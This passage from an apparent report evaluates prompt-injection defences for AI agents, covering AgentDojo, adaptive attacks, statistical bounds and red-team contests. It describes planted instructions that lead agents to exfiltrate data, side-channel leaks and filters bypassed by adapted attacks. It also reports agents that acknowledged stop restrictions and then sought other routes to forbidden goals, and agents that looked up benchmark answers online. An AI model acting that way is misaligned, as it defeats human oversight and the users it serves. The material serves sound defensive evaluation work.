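if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to that outsider

This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public place, but the secret can still influence which steps the agent takes. For example, an agent might book a large room if a confidential file says that a merger will go ahead, and a small room otherwise. Anyone who can see the bookings can then infer whether the merger will go ahead, even though the agent has not copied any confidential text.

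A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because once the agent had read a secret, it would in effect be unable to use any tool with publicly visible results. Their model also doesn't cover leaks through timing. CaMeL has similar limits, and its developers demonstrated two working side channels, or indirect routes by which information escapes.

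A longer proof doesn't necessarily cover more attacks or agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains about 31,600 lines of machine-checked mathematics and gives verdicts on 25 example agents. It leaves out side channels and attacks that make an agent do damage, such as deleting files, without leaking anything. It also leaves out agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, which is how an ordinary office agent works.

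### The system that actually runs

A proof applies to a particular piece of code or a mathematical model, and a company may run something different. *Agenra* narrows this gap by running the same functions that its proofs describe. Its users still have to trust the Lean compiler and the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the monitor. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time, so they don't apply if a company lets its agent make several calls at once.

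NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a file of rules. This once removed a rule that would have blocked all 14 of an airline's tools. But the checks test each rule for deadlock separately, so two rules that pass can still block each other. A company needs to inspect and test its live configuration to find out whether it has the tools, permissions and rules that the proof assumed.

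### What remains to be measured

A proof can show that a control meets its specification for every input in the formal model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it is better evidence of this than any benchmark. It can also show that a harmful outcome is impossible, provided that the specification describes the harm correctly and the proof's assumptions hold. Whether those assumptions hold at a particular company and how the control affects the agent's work are empirical questions.

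The loss of useful work may be unavoidable. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose a message says that the finance director has approved a payment, and the agent has no way to check. A true message and a forged one look identical, so the agent must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases:

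attack success rate = p

share of legitimate requests refused = 1 − p

Setting p to zero stops the attack but also makes the agent refuse every genuine request of this kind. A company can avoid this trade-off by giving the agent a reliable way to check whether a request is genuine, such as a call to the finance system, but it then has to trust that system. How much the trade-off matters depends on how often such messages arrive, which will differ between offices.

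A rule that works as designed can also stop an agent from doing most of its job. When Yu and colleagues corrected one rule that had failed to take effect, the number of attacks carried out on AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat tasks fell from 15 in 105 cases to none, but the agent's benign utility (the share of tasks it completes when not under attack) fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

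## What does a benchmark score show?

The figures for lost work under NOMOS and CaMeL came from AgentDojo, a benchmark consisting of tasks, attacks and a scoring rule for comparing systems. Even designers who rely on proofs use it to measure how much their agents can still do. To interpret a claim such as "0% attack success on AgentDojo", a buyer needs to know what the test contains, how it counts a success and how many separate cases the percentage is based on.

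### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in June 2024 with four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has tools for the agent to call and a state, which is the data those tools read and change. The workspace's state consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. A test case has four steps:

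1. The agent receives a user task, such as counting the appointments on a certain day.
2. The benchmark plants an instruction from the attacker in text that the agent has to read for that task. The attacker's goal might be to have a security code from the inbox sent to an outsider.
3. The agent works on the task, and its tool calls change the state.
4. Two pieces of ordinary code compare the state before and after the run. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

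Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against this because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Every user task meets every attacker goal in its environment, which is how 97 tasks become 629 cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
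| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A single average hides large differences between these cases. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, they succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but never achieved one of the travel goals. The success rate also ranged from 3.7% to 57.7% across four wordings of the planted instruction, so a score means little without the name of the attack.

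A control's score depends partly on the benchmark's mix of tasks. The tool filter, a simple control, has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. It cut attack success on AgentDojo to below 8%, largely because many of the user tasks only require reading something, while the attacks require sending or changing something. The tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. That share would be higher in an office where employees mostly ask the agent to send things, so the filter would provide less protection there.

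Researchers still rely on AgentDojo more than two years after its release. *Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026) calls it a popular testbed and reports 0% attack success for its own control. That result holds under "oracle task-level policies", so the control had a correct policy for each task. A company would have to write those policies itself. AgentDojo's test set has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, so two papers that report AgentDojo scores may not have used the same cases.

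The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that AgentDojo and four other benchmarks contain only direct tasks and template attacks, which are not tailored to the task. It also recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of relying on a pass-or-fail check of the final state. A final-state check could miss an agent that opened a confidential file on an attacker's instruction but failed to send it anywhere.

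### What zero successes can rule out

A control that stops the attack in all 629 cases may still have a true failure rate above zero. A control that fails once in a thousand attacks would have a better than even chance of a perfect score on a test of this size.

Statisticians deal with this by finding the failure rate, p, at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶²⁹ = 0.05

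p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.48%

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would end without a single success for the attacker. There is a convenient shortcut for any number of cases, n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For AgentDojo, 3 ÷ 629 also gives 0.48%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but AgentDojo's are not. Each user task appears in five to nine cases that differ only in the attacker's goal. An agent that handles a task safely under one attacker goal will often handle it safely under another, because it takes the same steps and reads the same messages, so the second case adds less information than the first.

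The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs. Suppose the result of one case has variance σ². The sum of m independent results has variance mσ². If any two results from the same task have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρσ², and the variance becomes:

mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

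effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

AgentDojo has 629 ÷ 97, or about 6.5, cases per task. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 3.74. The effective sample is then 168 cases, and the upper bound rises to 3 ÷ 168, or about 1.8%. Other assumptions give other bounds:

| Assumed correlation within a task | Effective sample | Upper bound after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 629 | 0.48% |
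| 0.2 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 97 | 3.1% |

Testers can't tell from a perfect score which row is right, because identical results contain no variation from which to estimate a correlation. They could estimate it from runs without the control, but adding the control might change it. The cases also share only 27 attacker goals. If all the cases with the same goal gave the same result, the effective sample would be 27 and the bound about 11%.

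Published error bars can be too narrow because they treat related cases as independent. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 69.0% of its tasks without an attack, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. That margin would be right for 629 independent cases, but the figure is based on only 97 different tasks. With 97 independent tasks, the margin would be about 9.2 points.

Even the widest of these bounds applies only to cases produced in the same way as the test cases. The AgentDojo team wrote its cases by hand rather than drawing them at random from all the attacks that companies face, so the bound does not apply to those attacks. Real attackers also look for whatever gets through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter called PIGuard stopped all of a fixed set of attacks but only 72% of attacks adapted to get past it. The bound also does not apply to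 a company whose software resembles none of the four environments, and running more cases from those environments would not change that.

### Tests written by a control's developers

A program can generate test cases much faster than people can write them, so it is easy to get a very large sample. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, September 2026) tested its control on 60,000 generated cases. The control, VeriWeave, sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether to allow an action, deny it or send it to a human for review. A prohibition overrides any permission, an unfamiliar action goes to review, and some actions require evidence, such as a current change ticket.

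The test set, GovernBench, has 2,000 cases from each of 30 random seeds (the numbers that start a random generator). The cases cover five fields, including healthcare, finance and office work. A set of rules, called the oracle, labels each case with the right decision. VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.88% of cases (95% interval 98.76% to 98.99%) and never allowed an action that the oracle would have stopped.

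The paper calculates its interval from the 30 seeds to avoid "the fiction that all 60,000 cases are independent draws from a real deployment". The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and four times as many seeds would make it about half as wide. But every new case would come from the same generator, which can produce only the kinds of situation programmed into it. The paper acknowledges that the oracle encodes the same rules about evidence and review that VeriWeave is designed to enforce. The high score therefore mainly shows that two programs with matching rules agree, which is evidence that VeriWeave meets its specification.

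In the first of two further checks, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sent requests to the running service. It gave the expected decision in all 12 test scenarios and handled 40,040 requests, up to 32 at a time, without a failure. This is good evidence that the software is reliable under load on the hardware they used, but it doesn't show whether the rules suit a real office.

The second check compared VeriWeave's decisions with human judgement. The authors constructed 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules and recorded VeriWeave's decisions. Two people then labelled the cases separately without seeing those decisions. They agreed on every case, labelling 80 actions as allow, 20 as review and 50 as deny. VeriWeave's decisions matched their labels in 80% of cases. It allowed nothing that they would have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5%) to review. If a review counts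 as a refusal, 30 of VeriWeave's 100 refusals were needless, a false-deny rate of 30% in Tallam's sense.

The absence of wrongly allowed actions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only 70 of the cases contained an action that VeriWeave could wrongly allow. The upper bound on the error rate for those cases is 3 ÷ 70, or about 4.3%.

VeriWeave's developers had already given the 150 cases provisional labels. These differed from the human labels in 30 cases, and in each one the developers had chosen "review" where the human labelers chose "allow". The paper's discussion implies that VeriWeave got these same 30 cases wrong. If so, it would have scored 100% against its developers' labels, and it lost 20 points only because it was scored against other people's labels.

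Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also scored exactly 80% when they ran equivalent rules, which suggests that the score reflects the rules more than the software that enforces them. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human labels in 97.3% of cases and allowed nothing it shouldn't have. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reply that a model's answers are not a repeatable authorisation that an auditor can replay. That is a fair point about accountability, but the 30 unnecessary reviews are still a burden.

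The human check also has weaknesses. The authors still wrote all the cases, and complete agreement between two people may mean the cases were unusually clear. The paper calls for replication with more reviewers and cases that arise naturally in use.

Tasks written by somebody else can expose weaknesses that a developer's own tasks miss. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that attacks on Grok-4 with the paper's defence switched on succeeded 0.9% of the time on the paper's own tasks and 47.3% of the time on tasks from AgentDojo. The defence depended on the model raising a safety flag that software could read, which Grok-4 rarely did on the banking and travel tasks. With the two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, the defence held attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

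### When the tasks suit the control

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Benign utility on AgentDojo is meant to measure how much useful work an agent does. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple for this. Only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a control that makes the agent stick to its first plan lowers benign utility very little. AgentDojo's data also rarely contain legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. A filter can therefore delete every instruction it finds and still appear to leave the agent useful.

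Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 cases in which every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They tested ten defences, and almost all were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and the tool filter, which both depend on an initial plan, lost a great deal of utility. Utility fell to nearly zero with two of the filters, PIGuard and one from ProtectAI.

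These losses are probably larger than an ordinary office would see, because AgentDyn puts the difficult features into every task. An agent has to replan when an employee asks it to "do whatever the event organiser needs", but not when the request is to count tomorrow's meetings. A company has to know how common requests that need replanning are before it can predict its own loss from either benchmark.

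### Errors in the scoring

A mistake in the scoring code can distort every result that depends on it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious one in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. The agent chose tools for each part of a task, and the benchmark then added the attacker's tools to that selection, even if the agent hadn't chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full list, which still contained the attacker's tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

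The same benchmark measured useful work by checking whether the agent had called certain tools. Some models earned a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step, whether or not they had done anything meaningful.

AgentDojo had milder faults. Some planted instructions replaced information that the task required, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. In another case, the checking code required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then a second one would fail. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such faults, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The benchmark had caused some of the failures that earlier papers in effect attributed to attacks.

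### Leakage

Leakage happens when test items, or close copies of them, reach a system before or during the test. The system can then score well by recognising the items, and its score will be higher than it would be on new ones.

Developers of prompt-injection detectors often train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Both parts reflect the habits of whoever compiled the dataset. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which this practice inflated a standard measure of accuracy by several points, compared with testing on a dataset left entirely out of training. Many of the features the detectors relied on were shortcuts specific to a dataset.

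Such a shortcut can arise from the make-up of the data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious text and five contain only harmless text. A detector could label every message in those eleven correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, without learning anything about attacks.

Leakage of a benchmark into a language model's training data is harder to rule out. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo tests with models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release, and their filter still blocked almost everything. This check isn't possible for new models, because AgentDojo's tasks and recorded conversations have been public since 2024.

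An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cybersecurity agents that found solutions to their exercises in online blogs, and web-browsing agents that opened the page where the benchmark's data was stored. Researchers discovered this by reading records of what the agents did, and would not have seen it in the final scores.

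### Missing baselines and selective reporting

A score needs a baseline, a result for the same test with no control or with a very simple one. On the benchmark InjecAgent, the filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues built held attack success to 0.3%. But the basic attacks succeeded only 8.3% of the time against an agent with no defence, and repeating the user's request after each tool call brought that down to 1.0%. InjecAgent also doesn't measure utility, so a control that blocked everything would get a perfect score on attack success.

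The filter is a useful baseline for AgentDojo. It is a language model prompted to remove suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. This simple design reached 0% attack success with GPT-4o, while the agent completed 74.1% of its ordinary tasks. If a far more complicated control also reaches 0%, its developer still has to show what the complexity adds.

Baselines can also come from a different experiment. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported a benign utility of 83.0% for the undefended GPT-4o agent, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had measured 69.0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table also repeats, to two decimal places, figures published with AgentDojo for four existing defences, so it appears to combine old and new runs. With the tool filter, the agent completed 73.1% of its tasks, which is four points above the older baseline and ten below the newer one. Readers can't tell whether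 the filter helps or hinders ordinary work unless they know which baseline to compare it with.

Selective reporting can make even a correct calculation misleading. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a control on 100 attacks each, and every version lets through 2% of attacks on average. Each version has a 13% chance of blocking all 100. If the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one version does so. If the team publishes only that version's result, readers will calculate an upper bound of 3% on the share of attacks it lets through and believe the result came from a single, fair test.

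Readers can rarely detect this because they can't see the unpublished runs. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* also selects among its results, but does so visibly. It reports the 47.3% result for Grok-4, calls it an anomaly and sets it aside when concluding that its findings on attacks carry over to AgentDojo. This is much less harmful, because readers who disagree can put the result back in. Buyers who plan to use Grok-4 need that result more than any other in the table.

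### Testing whether an agent will stop

Attack success and benign utility don't measure whether a person can stop an agent, which Summer Yue could not do from her phone. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) introduced ControlBench to try to test this. It contains 900 dangerous tasks in six categories, such as gathering information about a company's internal systems or evading its monitoring. Each task comes with a restriction, such as a stop signal or a limit on permissions. The agent fails if it still makes material progress towards the forbidden result.

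An OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.2 failed in 63% of cases. It failed in 58% with a set of publicly available safety skills and in 59% with a system that selects skills automatically. All three versions failed at least 90% of the time in the internal information-gathering category. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same goal.

The differences between the three versions are small. If all the results were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about 4.5 percentage points. The five-point improvement is barely larger than that, and the four-point improvement is smaller.

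It is also not entirely clear what ControlBench measures. The agent receives a dangerous request and its restriction together, so a failure may show that the agent should have refused at the outset, rather than that it ignored an order to stop halfway through. A language model judges each run, which carries the risk that Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to avoid. The paper's definition of controllability requires an agent to remain useful when nobody is restricting it, but the main results don't include a completion rate for ordinary tasks.

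There is also leakage, because the automatic system learns from the test while taking it. It works through the tasks in batches of eight, draws lessons from runs that the judge marked as harmful or nearly harmful, and applies them to later batches. It still failed 59% of the time, so there is no good score for leakage to explain, but leakage would make a lower failure rate hard to interpret.

Both sets of safeguards are instructions that the agent reads, so, like Yue's request to check with her first, they can't block an action. The results are evidence against relying on written instructions to stop an agent, but they don't show how well a stop mechanism enforced by separate software would work.

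### What a good score supports

A benchmark is most useful for comparing controls under the same conditions. If testers change only the control and keep the model, tools, tasks, attacks and scoring the same, any difference in the results must come from the control or from chance. Repeated runs help to separate the two. Testers can also compare the controls case by case, which removes much of the noise caused by some cases being harder than others. Such comparisons need not be expensive, since a full set of AgentDojo attacks cost about $35 to run on GPT-4o in 2024.

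Debenedetti and colleagues tested a prompt-injection detector and the tool filter in this way. Both held attack success to about 7% or 8%, with too small a gap between them to mean much. The agent completed 41.5% of its ordinary tasks with the detector and 73.1% with the filter. The 32-point difference is much larger than the margin of error, even counting only 97 independent tasks, so the filter is clearly the better choice for that agent on those tasks.

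Synthetic cases can also support comparisons. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed VeriWeave's evidence check and reran GovernBench, the share of attacked cases that VeriWeave wrongly allowed rose from zero to 57%. Removing its check for contradictory evidence raised the share to only 0.7%. An engineer can use these results to decide which parts of the design to protect, even though neither percentage predicts how often a real attack would succeed.

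A ranking still depends on the tasks used to produce it. The tool filter did well on AgentDojo partly because an agent can plan most of those tasks in advance. On AgentDyn, where it can't, the same filter made the agent much less useful. A company choosing between controls should therefore first check which benchmark's tasks are more like its own.

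## Does the result hold against an attacker who knows the control?

A benchmark like AgentDojo uses the same attacks against every control, but a real attacker can study a control and design an attack to get past it. Testers imitate this in an adaptive evaluation, where the attacker knows or observes the control and revises the attack in response. Filters that looked almost perfect against fixed attacks have done badly in these evaluations. Controls that restrict the agent's actions have done better so far, although fewer researchers have tried to defeat them.

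### What a fixed set of attacks measures

Let r(a) be the share of cases in which attack a succeeds against a particular control. A static evaluation, which uses attacks chosen without reference to the control, measures r(a) for the attacks on a list. An attacker only needs the best attack available:

what an attacker can achieve = the largest r(a) among all the attacks the attacker can find

The highest rate on the list is therefore only a lower limit, however many cases the testers run.

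This matters because the best attacks may not resemble the listed ones. A control's developers can see the list too, and a filter trained on similar attacks may learn only their wording. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most defences they examined have this weakness. They check whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection, not whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, so an attacker may get past them by rewording an injection while keeping its goal.

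Researchers met the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, inputs such as images altered to make software misclassify them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They consider the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of defences against adversarial examples was a decade ago. Developers now often reuse old collections of attacks, or run general-purpose attack software without adapting it to the defence.

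### The terms of an adaptive test

To interpret a success rate from an adaptive test, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew and could observe, how large the budget was, how many attempts each case allowed and when the testers stopped.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the control works, because designs leak and attackers can buy products and study them. He et al. give the attacker every technical detail except secret credentials.

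Access is what the attacker can observe while working. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. The attacker can inspect the model's internal calculations at the first level, see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs at the second, and see only the finished output at the third. Ma and colleagues allow even less in AutoDojo, where the attacker learns only whether an attack worked. They compare this to a thief who redirects payments to his own account and can count the payments that arrive.

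An attacker's access to the target model can matter a great deal. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. But an attacker who can pay to use the same model as the victim can develop attacks on it directly.

An attacker's budget may be computing time, queries to the model or hours of human work. Nasr and colleagues set it high because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not what resources that takes. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could defeat in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. A company may still care about the resources needed, since few attackers will spend more than they can gain.

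Testers should choose the number of attempts and the stopping rule in advance. If they stop when they run out of ideas, they will record a lower attack success rate than a more persistent team would, and a control's own developers have a reason to stop early.

Four recent studies made very different choices:

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker observes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
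| Nasr and colleagues | The control's design | Depends on the attack, up to the model's internals | Large computing budget, plus a contest with over 500 people |
| Ma and colleagues | Only the general kinds of control in use | Whether each attack succeeded | Six rounds of revision for each target |
| He and colleagues | Everything except secret credentials | The agent's behaviour | Six automated methods, on 40 cases |
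| Narisetty and colleagues | The control's design | No feedback used to revise the attack | One handwritten attack template |

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, attacking each with the method they thought most likely to work. The attacks came from automated optimisation, automated search and human contestants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

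Two of the defences show how large the gap can be for agents. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The successful attacks were of the same kinds that work on a model with no such defence.

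These results cover less than "12 defences broken" suggests. Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks, in which the user seeks forbidden content, and those tests don't involve an agent using tools. Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. They also attacked each defence separately, whereas a company might use several together. Narisetty and colleagues point out that all 12 work on or inside the model, by training it, prompting it or screening its text. Nasr and colleagues didn't test controls that use fixed rules to restrict what the agent can do.

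### What a cheap attacker achieves

Ma and colleagues object that people often helped to produce the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which makes the test hard to repeat or run at scale. AutoDojo automates the process with a language model, which generates an attack, receives its success rate and revises it, for six rounds. Each attack has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

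They tested ten controls on five models. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose as follows:

| Control | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI filter the text the agent reads. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions, but it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

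The size of the increase depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose from zero to only 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without any control, so almost any control would have looked excellent.

Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the action completely, while "do everything on my to-do list" makes the action depend on what the agent reads. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases with the first kind of request and 54.2% with the second. An attacker can add an item to the to-do list that reads like ordinary data, and a filter that looks for instructions may miss it. Ma and colleagues say that people typically give agents requests that leave something open.

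Against some weak controls, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack, partly because Ma and colleagues required every new attack to differ from the ones the search began with. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so a buyer should look at the higher of the two attack success rates.

He and colleagues also found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence they tested on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they recorded the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. Across defences, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some defences that had done well against fixed attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

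However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which He and colleagues selected because they were vulnerable. The fixed attacks might also have done better on those 40, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 would settle this. The sample is also small, and a rate of 50% on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points.

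### The effect of repeated attempts

He and colleagues propose their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to check its actions against the user's request. None of the six adaptive methods succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. Six methods on 40 cases make 240 attacks per model, so these averages mean 7 and 9 successes. An attacker who tried all six methods on every case could do much better than these averages. If each success fell on a different case, the attacker would succeed on 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%) with the first model and 9 (22.5%) with the second.

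An attacker is also more likely to succeed after repeated attempts with one method. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which was attacked in coding environments using an adaptive testing tool made by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred.

If every attempt on every case had the same independent chance of success, p, the rate after k attempts would be:

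success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.7%, this gives about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported rates are lower because the cases differ in difficulty. Early attempts succeed on the easy cases, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts.

A very simple model with two kinds of case fits the figures well. Suppose that 63% of cases are vulnerable and that each attempt on them succeeds 7.46% of the time, while the other 37% never fall:

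| Attempts | Reported | All cases equally hard | 63% of cases vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three figures can't prove that this model is right. The 63% was chosen to match the last of them, and other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit too. In this model the success rate doesn't rise any further after a hundred attempts, but it would keep rising if the remaining cases were hard rather than impossible. Narisetty and colleagues write that the probability of failure "climbs toward certainty under repetition". That is possible, but these figures don't establish it.

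In either case, the single-attempt rate is misleading on its own. An attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed in more than half of the cases, but a buyer who sees only the 4.7% figure might expect the model to withstand nearly every attack. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 4.5, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to its current products, but the same problem arises for any model tested with one attempt per case.

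US government testers noticed this effect early. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, reported their work in a January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. When the testers repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* by Weights & Biases. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to reach 82%, so these cases must have differed in difficulty too.

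Readers should also check how a success rate over repeated attempts was counted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a success rate of about 5% for attacks on GPT-5, and 30% over four attempts. If each attempt succeeds in 5% of cases, four attempts can succeed in no more than 20% of cases, so the two figures can't both describe the same four attempts unless the 5% is a very rough average.

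The number of attempts that matters for a company depends on how it responds to suspicious messages. An attacker can easily send an office agent a hundred emails, but may get only a few attempts if the company blocks the sender after the first suspicious message or an employee investigates it. A control can therefore reduce harm by limiting the number of attempts, even if each attempt is just as likely to succeed. A test with one attempt per case would miss this benefit.

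### Public competitions

Competitions let testers collect many more ideas for attacks than a research team could produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants tried to make agents based on 22 models break their rules. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

That is about 3.3% of attempts, but the percentage is weak evidence about the models because it falls when beginners submit many hopeless attacks and rises when somebody reuses one that works. An agent could resist 97% of attempts and still have been defeated at least once in every scenario.

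A later contest concentrated on prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reports on it. According to Gray Swan, which ran the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, or almost 600 per person, and no model "came out clean". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

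*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also draws attention to attacks that are concealed from the user. Users tend to see only the agent's final reply, so an attack can do its damage while the reply looks normal. An employee who reads the office agent's summary of the morning's work may have no reason to suspect that the agent also sent a file to an outsider. Companies that rely on users to report attacks will therefore miss some.

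The contest is strong evidence against any claim that one of these 13 models is immune. It is much less useful for judging a particular control, because the published totals compare models and don't show how the same agent performs with and without the control. The totals also don't predict how often a company will be attacked, because the contestants were there to attack, unlike most people who email a company.

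### Controls that restrict actions

The best counter-evidence concerns Progent, a control that checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as the agent works. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

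Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attacker goal in its environment, and ran the study three times. Their adaptive attack was designed to make the rule-writing model, the only part of Progent that isn't deterministic, permit the harmful action.

| Environment | No control, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
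|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack, but the evidence about the adaptive attack is weaker. The percentages correspond to 17 successes in 480 runs for the standard attack against Progent and 13 for the adaptive one. There is no sign of an overall increase, but there are too few successes to detect a small one. In banking, successes rose from 4 to 8 in 216 runs. The Progent paper dismisses this increase as within one standard deviation, but the increase is 1.8 points and the reported standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.3. Even so, there are too few successes to show that the increase is real.

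The workspace tasks are no use for judging Progent, because the agent ignored the planted instructions in them even with no control. Without these tasks, the three means would be 38.7%, 6.3% and 3.9%.

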